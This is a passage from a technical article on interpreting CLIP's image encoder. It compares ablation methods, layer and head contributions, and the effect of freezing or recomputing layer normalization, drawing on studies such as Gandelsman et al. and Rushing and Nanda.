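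The replacement happens after the encoder has run. If $S$ contains the attention term of block 5, blocks 6 to 24 have still received the real output of that attention layer, and whatever they added in response is still in the sum. The ablation therefore removes only a direct effect. A layer that the whole network depends on can be replaced without any loss if it acts through later layers. Self-repair can't affect the result, because no layer is recomputed after the replacement. The scale of the final layer normalization also stays frozen.

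### Other values to put in a term's place

The average is only one possible replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several, including these four:

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average.
- Resample ablation inserts the value that the component had on another input, picked at random.
- Optimal ablation inserts whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the average.

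All four methods delete the same information, because the inserted value never depends on the current input. They can still do different amounts of damage, because the inserted value can itself disrupt the model. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state and produce activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Optimal ablation causes the least spoofing. The expected loss under resampling is an average of the losses from many possible constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

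In their test on GPT-2-small, a language model, the model had to name the person who receives something in a sentence. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So about two thirds of the damage measured by mean ablation for a typical component was a side effect of the inserted value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a reason why zeros do worst. All components read from and write to the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones into states they don't normally encounter. With zero ablation, the researchers had to keep more components in their reduced models to maintain performance.

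Both studies changed the component during the forward pass, that is, while the network was still computing. In CLIP's finished sum there are no later layers to confuse, and one can work out exactly how far each replacement moves the embedding. Let $c$ be the ablated term (or the sum of several), $\bar c$ its average over the images, and $V$ its variance, meaning the average squared distance between $c$ and $\bar c$. The average squared distance between the old embedding and the new one is then:

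| Replacement | Average squared change in the embedding |
|---|---|
| Zero | $V+\lVert\bar c\rVert^2$ |
| Mean | $V$ |
| Resample | $2V$ |
| Optimal for squared distance | $V$ |

Suppose a term is (4, 1) for half of the images and (4, −1) for the other half. Replacing it with its average, (4, 0), changes the embedding by 1 in squared distance, which is the term's variance. Replacing it with a random image's term changes the embedding by 2 on average, and replacing it with zeros changes it by 17. The mean is the constant that minimizes the average squared distance, so Li and Janson's objection to mean ablation mostly doesn't apply to CLIP's direct effects. A different constant could still give slightly higher accuracy, since accuracy and squared distance are different measures.

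In this example, 1 of the 17 comes from the term's variation and 16 from its constant part. Mean-ablation leaves the constant part in place, which limits what we can conclude from the ablation.

### The MLP terms

Gandelsman and colleagues tested three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. OpenCLIP's developers had trained them on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. Gandelsman and colleagues computed both the averages and the accuracies on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. They averaged out all of an encoder's MLP terms at once.

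| Encoder | MLP terms | Accuracy with all terms intact | Accuracy with MLP terms averaged | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 70.22% | 67.04% | −3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 75.25% | 74.12% | −1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 77.95% | 76.30% | −1.65 |

Averaging out the MLP layers in ViT-L/14 turned nearly half of the 49 terms into constants and reduced the number of correct answers by about 565 out of 50,000. Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that the direct effect of the MLP layers is negligible. This conclusion fits ViT-L/14 better than ViT-B/16, where the number of errors rose by about a ninth.

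The MLP terms can be large even if mean-ablating them has little effect. Suppose CLIP classifies equal numbers of dog and cat photos using the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". The attention terms add −8 to this difference for every dog and −12 for every cat, and the MLP terms add 10 for every photo. The totals are +2 for dogs and −2 for cats, so CLIP gets every photo right. Replacing the MLP terms with their average changes nothing, because they are the same for every photo. Setting them to zero leaves −8 and −12, so CLIP classifies every photo as a cat. Mean-ablation therefore gives the MLP terms an importance of zero, even though CLIP needs them to classify the dogs correctly and they are larger than the 4-point difference between dogs and cats.

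The real MLP terms may be somewhat like this. In their later paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers as close to constant. The accuracies in the table would be the same whether a nearly constant term was long or short. The table supports the narrower claim that differences in the MLP terms between images have little direct influence on which ImageNet class CLIP picks. It also doesn't measure any effect the MLP layers have by changing the input of later attention layers.

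One advantage of ignoring constants is that the way one divides the constant part of the final layer normalization among the terms affects mean-ablation results much less than it affects the terms' raw sizes.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If "dog" beats "cat" by 9 points before an ablation and by 1 point after it, the image counts as correct both times. An ablation can also correct some predictions while spoiling others, and accuracy shows only the net result. A drop of 1.13 points could mean that 565 images changed from right to wrong, or that 2,565 did while 2,000 changed from wrong to right. Li and Janson avoid this by comparing the ablated model with the full model's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so a change in either direction counts as damage. The changes that accuracy misses matter when people use CLIP's embedding for something other than picking a class. An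 image generator or a search engine takes in the whole vector, including differences that leave the winning class the same.

The 2023 paper also shows that the accuracy losses from separate ablations don't simply add up. Averaging what the class token contributes to itself through attention lowers the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 0.85 points. Doing this together with the MLP ablation gives an accuracy of 67.32%, slightly above the 67.04% for the MLP ablation alone. One replacement evidently undid some of the errors the other caused.

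### The attention terms, from the first layer up

Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the term of the first attention layer, then the terms of the first two, and so on to the last, measuring accuracy each time. In all three encoders, accuracy hardly changed as long as the last four attention layers were left intact, but it fell drastically when those were averaged too.

Another experiment in the same paper tested how well the late layers of ViT-L/14 work by themselves. The researchers averaged out all 24 MLP terms and the first 20 attention terms at once. In the remaining four attention layers, they restricted each head's contribution to 60 directions that match text descriptions. Together, these changes lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the image-to-image variation in the 44 averaged terms can't have contributed much to the classification.

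"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" concludes that CLIP constructs its image representation mainly in these late attention layers. This is right if "constructs" means the final step, in which heads write vectors into the class token. But those heads read from patch tokens that all the earlier layers have processed. CLIP may need an attention layer in block 5 to recognize dogs, for example, and that layer's effect on the patch tokens would appear in the sum as part of the terms for blocks 21 to 24.

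The pattern also holds for OpenAI's own ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks. When Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the cumulative ablation on it in the neuron paper, the last three attention layers (9, 10 and 11, counting from 0) had the largest direct effects. The number of important layers seems to stay about the same as encoders get deeper, with three or four in encoders with 12 blocks and four in those with 24 and 32. This is based on only four models, and on judging by eye where a curve turns down.

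### A replication with four encoders

Peng and colleagues ran similar ablations in October 2025, to justify treating the MLP and initial-token terms as constants in their patch vectors. They also tried what happens when all the attention terms become constants and the others stay. Their ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

| Terms averaged | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
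| None | 65.63 | 68.58 | 74.01 | 76.40 |
| Initial token | 64.96 | 68.16 | 73.72 | 75.88 |
| All MLP terms | 64.52 | 67.73 | 73.22 | 75.36 |
| Initial token and all MLP terms | 64.27 | 67.09 | 73.15 | 75.28 |
| All attention terms | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

An embedding that was the same for every image would score exactly 0.1%, because the classifier would always pick the same class and each class makes up a thousandth of the images. All four encoders drop close to that level when the attention terms are averaged, but lose between 0.9 and 1.5 points when everything except the attention terms is averaged. The variation in the attention terms is therefore both necessary and nearly sufficient for classifying ImageNet.

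The MLP terms may still contain information about the class, despite the result in the last row. The averaged attention terms add the same large vector to every image's embedding, and this vector raises the scores of some classes more than others. If this effect is larger than the differences between images in the MLP terms, CLIP will predict the same few classes whatever the MLP terms contain. Training a classifier on the MLP terms alone would test whether they contain class information.

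Peng and colleagues averaged over each batch of images instead of the whole dataset. This could have been a serious flaw if every batch had contained images of a single class, because the average attention term would have pointed to that class and replacing the terms would have deleted little information. The near-zero accuracies rule this out, since they show that the averages didn't reveal the class.

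The drop of 0.3 to 0.7 points from averaging the initial token is harder to explain. The token's term differs between images only in length, so replacing it with its average should change very little. Either these differences in length cause the whole drop, or the ablation also removed something else, such as the class token's contribution to itself through attention.

The two studies also report different results for the MLP terms of ViT-B/16. Averaging them lowers accuracy by 3.18 points in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment and by 0.85 in Peng and colleagues'. The intact models' accuracies also differ, by 1.2 to 1.6 points for the three sizes that both studies tested, so the set-ups can't have been identical. The text templates, the model weights and the method of averaging could each contribute. The MLP terms probably matter little for this task, but the exact size of the drop is less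 certain.

### From the last layer down

Cumulative ablation has its own weakness, because the result depends on the order in which we average out the layers. Imagine three layers that each add 2 to the "dog" minus "cat" difference for every dog and −2 for every cat. Each layer's average is zero, and any one layer is enough to classify all the photos. If we average them out from the first layer up, accuracy stays perfect until we reach the third, so only the third seems to matter. If we start from the third and work down, only the first seems to matter. A curve that stays flat and then collapses could therefore mean that only the late layers matter, or that every layer contains the same information.

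Ablating in the opposite order separates the two possibilities, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did this for six encoders. They started with the last layer and worked back to the first, replacing each layer's contribution with its average and measuring ImageNet accuracy. One of the six was an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The others differed in design and training:

| Encoder | Training data | Training method | Accuracy as ablation moves back from the last layer |
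|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Subset of LAION-2B | Matching images to text | Falls quickly to zero |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | LVD-142M | Self-supervised | Falls quickly to zero |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Self-supervised | Declines gradually |
| DeiT (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Class labels | Declines gradually |
| Swin Base | ImageNet | Class labels | Declines gradually |
| MaxViT Small | ImageNet | Class labels | Declines gradually, with little loss from the last four layers |

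CLIP's late terms can classify the images without the early ones, but not vice versa. CLIP therefore differs from the example with three interchangeable layers, and the 2023 finding about the last four attention layers isn't an artifact of averaging out the early layers first.

By contrast, Balasubramanian and colleagues had to ablate more than half of the layers in the encoders trained on ImageNet before accuracy reached zero. They suggest that these models encode features useful for ImageNet redundantly, in many layers at once. "Redundantly" here means that several terms in the sum point towards the right class, as in the three-layer example. This is different from self-repair, because the ablation doesn't change the other layers' outputs.

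A gradual decline is also weaker evidence for redundancy than it looks, because accuracy would fall step by step even if each layer handled different classes, such as birds in one and vehicles in another. MaxViT provides better evidence. Replacing its last four layers with constants has little effect on accuracy, so whatever they contribute directly to the classification must be largely available from other terms.

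It is unclear why the two groups differ. Class labels can't be the whole explanation, because DINO trained without them and still declines gradually. The training data could explain the difference, as Balasubramanian and colleagues' grouping implies, but only two of the six encoders learned from data other than ImageNet, and those two differ from the rest in other ways too. The other four had also trained on ImageNet, while classifying its images is a new task for CLIP, which has to pick the class through text. Testing all six on a dataset that none of them had trained on would be a fairer comparison.

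In all six models, the first few layers contributed little directly. On this point, the late-layer pattern extends beyond CLIP.

### Tasks other than ImageNet

All these layer ablations measure how well an encoder sorts photos into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Knowing where a photo was taken or how many objects it shows is useful for that task only if it helps identify the main object. A layer that contributes this kind of information could look unimportant on ImageNet but matter a great deal for another dataset.

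Evidence from other datasets covers parts of the network smaller than whole layers, but it shows that the same ablation can help or harm depending on the images. Gandelsman and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photos of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often goes wrong when the bird and the background don't match. When they averaged out the direct contributions of attention heads that seemed to specialise in location, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads also helped, but only to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The ablation of the location heads removed variation that was misleading CLIP, so measuring importance by lost accuracy would have given these heads a negative score.

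On another dataset, UrbanCars, Peng and colleagues found that the same method lowered ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 63.07% to 53.87%. The dataset shows cars with backgrounds and other objects that may or may not fit them. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 50.8% on images with an unusual background, but fell from 82.0% to 58.0% on images in which everything matched the usual pattern. Background information had been misleading in the first group and helpful in the second.

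Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, found a similar dependence on the task with a different kind of ablation. They suppressed heads while the encoder was running, so later layers received the changed vectors and the results mix direct and indirect effects. For a chosen head, they multiplied every attention weight on an image patch by 0.1, then rescaled the weights so that each token's weights again summed to 1. This moved most of the weight to the class token. Some information about the image still gets through, so this is a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms.

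They suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model, one at a time, and tested how well the model found the right image for a caption. They averaged how often the right image came first, in the top five and in the top ten. Suppressing a single head in layer 11 raised this average from 79.9% to 81.1%. The five heads whose suppression helped most were all in layers 9 to 11, late in the network, where ViT-B/32 also has its largest direct effects. Layers that are essential as a group can therefore contain heads that hurt performance on a particular task.

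Lin and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which heads to suppress together, and it typically chose 30% to 40% of them. Suppressing heads chosen using 500 ImageNet training images along with captioned photos raised ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy from 72.62% to 74.11%. This is consistent with the ablations in the finished sum, because here the later layers could adjust and the procedure looked specifically for combinations that help. The gains did not carry over to every kind of image. A test of ViT-B covered twelve types of image search, with heads chosen using ordinary captioned photos. The share of searches that put the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for pictures of code, calculations and text to translate.

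## Removing a term with the normalization fixed or recomputed

The ablations in CLIP's finished sum all kept the divisor of the final layer normalization at the value measured on the intact image. Recomputing the divisor after removing a term would have changed every remaining term's contribution to the embedding.

In the small example from the derivation, the class token was the sum of an attention term $a$, an MLP term $m$ and the initial token $z$. Removing $m$ leaves $(4,2,-2,0)$. The mean is still 1, because the entries of $m$ add up to zero, but the standard deviation falls from 3 to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Suppose the text embeddings of two classes are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, so their scores are the first and second entries of the output.

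| | Output | Winning class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | (1, 1.7, −1, −1) | Second |
| $m$ removed, scale frozen at 3 | (1, 1.03, −1, −0.33) | Second |
| $m$ removed, scale recomputed as 2.24 | (1.34, 1.15, −1.34, −0.45) | First |

Removing $m$ leaves the prediction unchanged if the scale is frozen, but changes it if the scale is recomputed. Cosines give the same winners. The original prediction has a cosine of 0.58 against 0.56 for the alternative with the frozen scale, and 0.51 against 0.59 with the recomputed one.

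Keeping the scale frozen shows how much of this particular embedding came from $m$. Recomputing it shows what the final normalization would have produced from a stream that lacked $m$. For most layers, neither calculation gives what CLIP would output if the layer were switched off, because the outputs of later layers would change too. The exception is the last MLP layer, which is followed only by the normalization and the projection, so removing its term and recomputing the scale gives its total effect.

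### What recomputing does to the ranking of classes

The following argument is a derivation from CLIP's formulas, not an experimental result. Let $x'$ be the class token's vector after the removal, $s$ the old divisor and $s'$ the new one. Write $v=P(\gamma\odot Cx')$ for the remaining terms after centring, scaling and projection, and $b=P\beta$ for the projected shift. Then

$$M_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{v}{s}+b\qquad\qquad M_{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{v}{s'}+b$$

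With $r=s/s'$, the second can be written in terms of the first:

$$M_{\text{recomputed}}=r\Big[M_{\text{frozen}}-\Big(1-\frac1r\Big)b\Big]$$

If the learned shift is zero, $b$ disappears and recomputing only multiplies the embedding by $r$. Every class score changes by the same factor, so the same class still has the highest score. If the example had no shift, the two outputs would be (1, 0.33, −1, −0.33) and (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45), and the first class would have the highest score in both cases.

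The shift breaks this because it isn't divided. When the other terms grow by a factor of $r$, the shift stays the same size, so it counts for less relative to them. For the ranking of classes, recomputing is equivalent to keeping the scale frozen and removing a fraction $1-1/r$ of the shift. In the example, $r$ is 1.34, so the fraction is about a quarter. The second class loses 0.18 as a result, which is more than its lead of 0.03.

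A small change of scale can reverse only predictions that were already close to a tie. Take two classes whose text embeddings have the same length. Let $A$ be the part of the gap between their scores that comes from $v/s$, and $B$ the part that comes from the shift. The gap is $A+B$ with the frozen scale and $rA+B$ with the recomputed one. The winner changes only if $B$ has the opposite sign to $A$ and $|B|$ lies between $|A|$ and $r|A|$. In the example, $A$ is 0.67, $B$ is −0.7 and $rA$ is 0.89. If $r$ had been 1.02, $rA$ would have been 0.68 and the second class would have kept its lead.

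The derivation assumes that removing a term also removes its mean. But Gandelsman and colleagues keep the mean of the intact vector fixed as well, so removing an MLP term with mean $\mu_m$ leaves an extra $-(\mu_m/s)P\gamma$ in the embedding, which the real normalization would have removed. In ViT-L/14, removing a head's term also removes 1/384 of the shift. Gentile and colleagues avoid the leftover mean by subtracting the mean from each head's output matrix in advance, so that a head's output always sums to zero. They leave out the division by the standard deviation because, as in the case without a shift, it doesn't change a vector's direction.

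### How much the scale changes

The new divisor follows from the old one. If $c$ is the removed term,

$$s'^2=s^2-2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,c)+\mathrm{var}(c)$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(x,c)$ is the average product of the centred entries of $x$ and $c$. In the example this is 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. The covariance includes the term's overlap with itself, so the divisor falls unless the term points strongly against the others.

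If ViT-L/14's 49 terms were equally long and perpendicular to each other, removing one would give $r=\sqrt{49/48}$, or about 1.01, and take away 1% of the shift. Removing all 24 MLP terms would give $r=\sqrt{49/25}=1.4$ and take away 29% of it. The real terms are neither equally long nor perpendicular, but fixing the scale is still a safer simplification when removing one head than when removing half the network.

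How much the divisor changes also depends on the kind of ablation. Mean-ablation replaces a term $c$ with its mean $\bar c$, so only the difference $\bar c-c$ affects the divisor. If the MLP terms are close to constant, as Gandelsman and colleagues report, averaging them should barely change the divisor. The small accuracy losses from averaging them would then be much the same with a recomputed scale. Setting the same terms to zero could change the divisor a great deal.

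### Evidence from CLIP

No published measurement on CLIP seems to compare the two versions. Gandelsman and colleagues used only the frozen scale. Lin and colleagues suppress heads in a running encoder, which recomputes the final normalization but also changes the later layers' outputs, so their accuracies don't isolate the effect of recomputing the normalization. An experiment that does would need little computation. It would involve saving the terms before the projection, because the standard deviation is computed over the 1,024 numbers in the stream, and then counting how many images change class when $s'$ replaces $s$.

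Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, write the output of a CLIP-style encoder in the same form, a matrix times a normalized vector plus a constant. The normalized vector always has length $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is its number of entries, so the length is 32 for ViT-L/14. The vector therefore lies on a sphere, which the matrix stretches and the constant moves off centre to give the embeddings. Recomputing the scale after removing a term puts the vector back on that sphere. Keeping the old scale generally doesn't, so the projection receives a vector that the real normalization would never produce.

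Chou and Alam also trained models that compare images and texts by squared distance instead of the cosine. Distance depends on the embeddings' length, and the final normalization lowered these models' accuracy. On ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 reached 35.17% without it and 29.48% with it, and a ViT-B/32 reached 28.97% without it and 22.22% with it. Ordinary CLIP models trained on the same data, with the cosine and the normalization, reached 34.73% (ViT-B/16) and 27.92% (ViT-B/32). This fits the idea that fixing the length does little harm when the cosine ignores it anyway. The support is only indirect, because Chou and Alam trained separate models and removed the whole normalization, not one term.

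*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) supports the other half of the derivation, that a constant vector can change which class scores highest. The paper covers a correction that moves CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along $g$, the vector between their averages. Subtracting $\alpha g$ from every image embedding changes the score of class $c$ by $-\alpha\langle g,t_c\rangle$, where $t_c$ is the class's text embedding. This helps some classes and hurts others, regardless of the image.

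Sato and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 with ten datasets, at $\alpha=0.5$, where the two averages coincide. The classes the formula favoured received more predictions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 across datasets and 0.84 on ImageNet. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy in most cases. At the correction strengths with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions changed from right to wrong, and on average two thirds of them went to five classes per dataset. At the best strengths, 1,556 changed from right to wrong and 3,487 from wrong to right, so a constant offset can also help.

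These numbers don't carry over to the normalization, because $g$ isn't the learned shift and the correction also moves the text embeddings. The correction also applies the same offset to every image, while $r$ varies by image. The numbers do show that constant offsets affect real CLIP predictions, not only examples with four numbers.

### Ranking photos against one text

A search engine ranks many photos against one text, which is the reverse of classification. The factor $r$ differs between photos, so it no longer cancels by itself.

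Suppose there is no shift and the text embedding is (1, 0). After a term is removed with the scale frozen, photo A has the embedding (4, 3) and photo B has (5, 12), so B has the higher dot product with the text, 5 to 4. If $r$ is 1.5 for A and 1 for B, recomputing the scale changes A's embedding to (6, 4.5) and leaves B's unchanged, so A has the higher dot product, 6 to 5. A has the higher cosine similarity in both cases, 0.80 to 0.38, because dividing by the embedding's length cancels the factor of 1.5.

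The embedding has to be divided by its new length. If both intact embeddings had length 13 and we kept dividing by 13, A's score would go from 0.31 to 0.46 while B's stayed at 0.38, and the order would change as before. Recomputing the standard deviation but not the length mixes the two methods, and the result answers neither question.

The same cancellation applies when we rank photos by one head's contribution without removing anything. If a head writes the same vector in two photos and one photo's divisor is twice as large, the head contributes half as much to that photo's embedding. Without a shift, the whole embedding is also inversely proportional to the divisor, so dividing the contribution by the embedding's length cancels the divisor. With a shift, the divisor cancels only partly, both here and after a removal. Recomputing the normalization then takes a different fraction of the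 shift away from each photo, so even the cosines can put the photos in a different order.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models multiply the normalized stream by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for each possible next word or word piece, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. They don't divide by the length of their output, so multiplying all the logits by the same factor changes the probabilities, though the most likely word stays the same. With only two options and logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%, and multiplying both logits by 1.34 raises it to 79%. In CLIP without a shift, even probabilities computed from the cosines would stay the same.

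Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this rescaling can make up for part of what an ablation takes away. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. For a head with no layers after it, they derived

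$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in direct effect, measured with the original divisor. The first term amplifies what the rest of the model had already contributed. The second is the loss from the head, amplified by the same ratio.

The formula also works for the second class in the CLIP example if "logit" means the score without the learned shift, which the derivation leaves out. That score is 1, and $m$ contributes 0.67 of it, so the change is 0.34 × 1 − 1.34 × 0.67 = −0.55. The loss is 0.11 smaller than the direct effect of $m$, although no other component changed. The first class gains 0.34, even though $m$ contributed nothing to it.

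Self-repair of this kind requires $S$ to be larger than $S'$. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. The divisor fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used its average, and on 100% when they used zeros. They suggest that components often push the stream in similar directions, so removing one shortens it. The covariance in the formula for $s'$ expresses the same relationship.

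Even a ratio close to 1 can matter. If two words' logits differ by 10, a ratio of 1.02 shifts the difference by 0.2. For comparison, a direct effect of 1 already counts as significant for a head in many models. Attention and MLP layers in Pythia-160M work in parallel, so only the normalization can compensate for a head in the last layer. Replacing one such head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

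Rushing and Nanda put the overall size of the effect at around 30%, but the figure is imprecise. Their introduction describes it as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging because the raw fractions were too extreme to interpret. They say the average could partly mean that the rescaling is larger than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the result as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

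They regard this self-repair as a mathematical side effect, not something the model has learned to do. They advise researchers to avoid inserting zeros or to freeze the normalization during an ablation. CLIP's decomposition already freezes the normalization, so its results can't show how much self-repair the final normalization would have caused.

### Freezing as a correction

Later work on language models deliberately freezes the standard deviation to correct gradients, which researchers use to estimate the importance of many components at once without removing each one. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (May 2025), Edin, Christensen and colleagues argue that an ordinary gradient understates what a component contributes because it includes how the component shrinks all the others as it grows. Like Ali and colleagues, they treat the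 standard deviation as a constant only when computing the gradients.

The CLIP example gives three different values for the importance of $m$:

| Method | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution with the scale frozen | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary gradient times $m$ | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Score lost by removing $m$ and recomputing | −0.34 | 0.55 |

For the second class, the ordinary gradient is too low by either standard. For the first class, it nearly equals the effect of removing $m$, which freezing the scale misses. Whether freezing corrects an error therefore depends on whether the goal is to measure what a component added or what would happen without it.

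Edin and colleagues' full method had the best results on a benchmark for locating the parts of a language model responsible for a task. It combines freezing the normalization with two other changes to the gradient. Freezing worked considerably better with one of these changes than alone, so the benchmark result isn't evidence for freezing on its own.

They also describe a similar effect in the softmax that computes attention weights. CLIP's split into heads and patches holds these weights fixed too. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens, and both tokens carry the value 1. With the weights fixed, removing the first token's term lowers the head's output from 1 to 0.5. Removing the first token's attention score and recomputing the softmax instead gives the second token a weight of 1, so the output stays at 1.

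*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) used freezing the normalization as an experimental control in a search for backup heads, which do little in the intact model but take over when others fail. In GPT-2 small, three main heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier research had identified eight backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by how much more damage removing each one did after the main three were removed.

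Shrinking divisors amplify everything that is left, so they could have produced such growth in any head. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the divisors fixed at their values from the intact model. The probability that a backup ranked above a non-backup rose from 0.941 to 0.983, based on 8 backups and 133 other heads. The backups kept roughly 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads dropped below zero. So the rescaling had mostly added noise, and the backups did take over. This control covers one well-studied task in one small model.

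In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) are more cautious about sums of direct effects. They studied how Pythia-410M's preference between two answers changes with the number of times a symbol appears in the prompt. As in CLIP's decomposition, they take the dot product of each head's output with a direction that represents the answer, then sum the results over heads. But they explicitly don't assume that this sum equals the effect of removing those heads, because the final normalization and the later layers can respond non-linearly.

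Li and colleagues write the effect of an intervention as the summed attribution plus a remainder, and prove that the effect and the summed attribution differ by no more than a bound on that remainder. The additivity of the residual stream doesn't guarantee that the bound is small, so that has to be assumed separately. A remainder of a given size matters more when the effect under study is weak. The preference changed by 0.239 with one ordering of the symbols and by 3.184 with another, so an error of 0.1 would be 42% of the first effect and 3% of the second. Li and colleagues therefore use the attributions only to shortlist 192 of the model's 384 heads, and choose the final sets of up to 12 heads by intervening on them.

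For direct effects in CLIP, the part of this remainder that comes from the final normalization is exactly $(r-1)\,v/s$. One can calculate it for every image from the saved terms, so a bound is unnecessary.

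## Splitting the late attention layers into heads

The layer ablations showed that most of the direct influence on ViT-L/14's classifications comes from its last four attention layers. Each of these layers has 16 heads, for a total of 64. Researchers have described these heads with text, replaced some heads' contributions with their averages, suppressed heads while the encoder runs, and analysed the weights without running the encoder.

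### What one head can write

A head's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its output, and they vary from image to image. Its value-output matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the same for every image and limits the outputs the head can produce.

The limit is tighter than the size of the matrix suggests. The value-output matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, but it is the product of two narrower matrices. The value matrix compresses a token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64, and the output matrix expands those 64 numbers to 1,024 again. Apart from learned biases, everything the head writes is thus a combination of 64 fixed directions, and projecting these into the 768-dimensional space shared with text can't create new ones. One head can reach at most a twelfth of that space's dimensions. (Its share of the normalization's constant part can add two more directions, $P\beta$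 and $P\gamma$, which are the same for all heads.)

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) ran 80,000 ImageNet images through the ViT-Large versions of several models, including OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. They analyzed each head's output with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In early layers, a head's first component explained about half of its variance. In late layers it explained about 10%, and more components were needed to reach 99%. Late heads still have preferred directions, since variance spread evenly over 64 directions would give each one 1.6%, but no single direction comes close to summarizing a typical late head.

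### A head's share of a text score

Like any other term in the sum, a head adds a share to the score for a text, equal to the inner product $\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h},t\rangle$ of its contribution and the text embedding. The head's effect on a classification between two classes is its share for one class minus its share for the other.

The following numbers are invented. CLIP has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" for a photo of a duck in a field:

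| | "Waterbird" | "Landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that responds to shapes | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Head that responds to locations | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| All other terms | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | −1 |

CLIP picks "landbird" because of the location head. Suppose that when the background is water, this head instead contributes 6 to "waterbird" and 1 to "landbird", and that half of the photos have a water background. Its average contribution is then 3.5 for both classes. Replacing its contribution with that average changes the totals to 22.5 for "waterbird" and 18.5 for "landbird", so CLIP classifies the duck correctly.

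*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to find heads that mislead CLIP. For each photo, the method gives all the credit to the head with the largest difference. It then compares the photos CLIP misclassified with those it classified correctly, using only photos whose background doesn't match the bird. Heads with clearly more credit among the misclassified photos are candidates for encoding the background. This avoids describing heads in words, which the researchers found laborious and often inconclusive, but it requires knowing or guessing which photos have a misleading background.

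### Describing heads with text

Gandelsman and colleagues did describe the heads in words, with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, which they generated with ChatGPT. They added some after seeing early results, for example more colours and letters. For one head at a time, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
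2. Compute the inner product of every description with every contribution.
3. Pick the description whose inner product varies most from image to image.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then return to step 2.

The first few descriptions often have a common theme. These are the top three for four of the 64 heads, where L22.H8 means head 8 of layer 22, counting from 0:

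| Head | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22.H8 | A photo with the letter V | A photo with the letter F | A photo with the letter D |
| L21.H11 | Photo captured in the Arizona desert | Picture taken in Alberta, Canada | Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil |
| L23.H10 | Image with six subjects | Image with four people | An image of the number 3 |
| L20.H5 | An image of Samoa | Urban nostalgia | A photo with the letter K |

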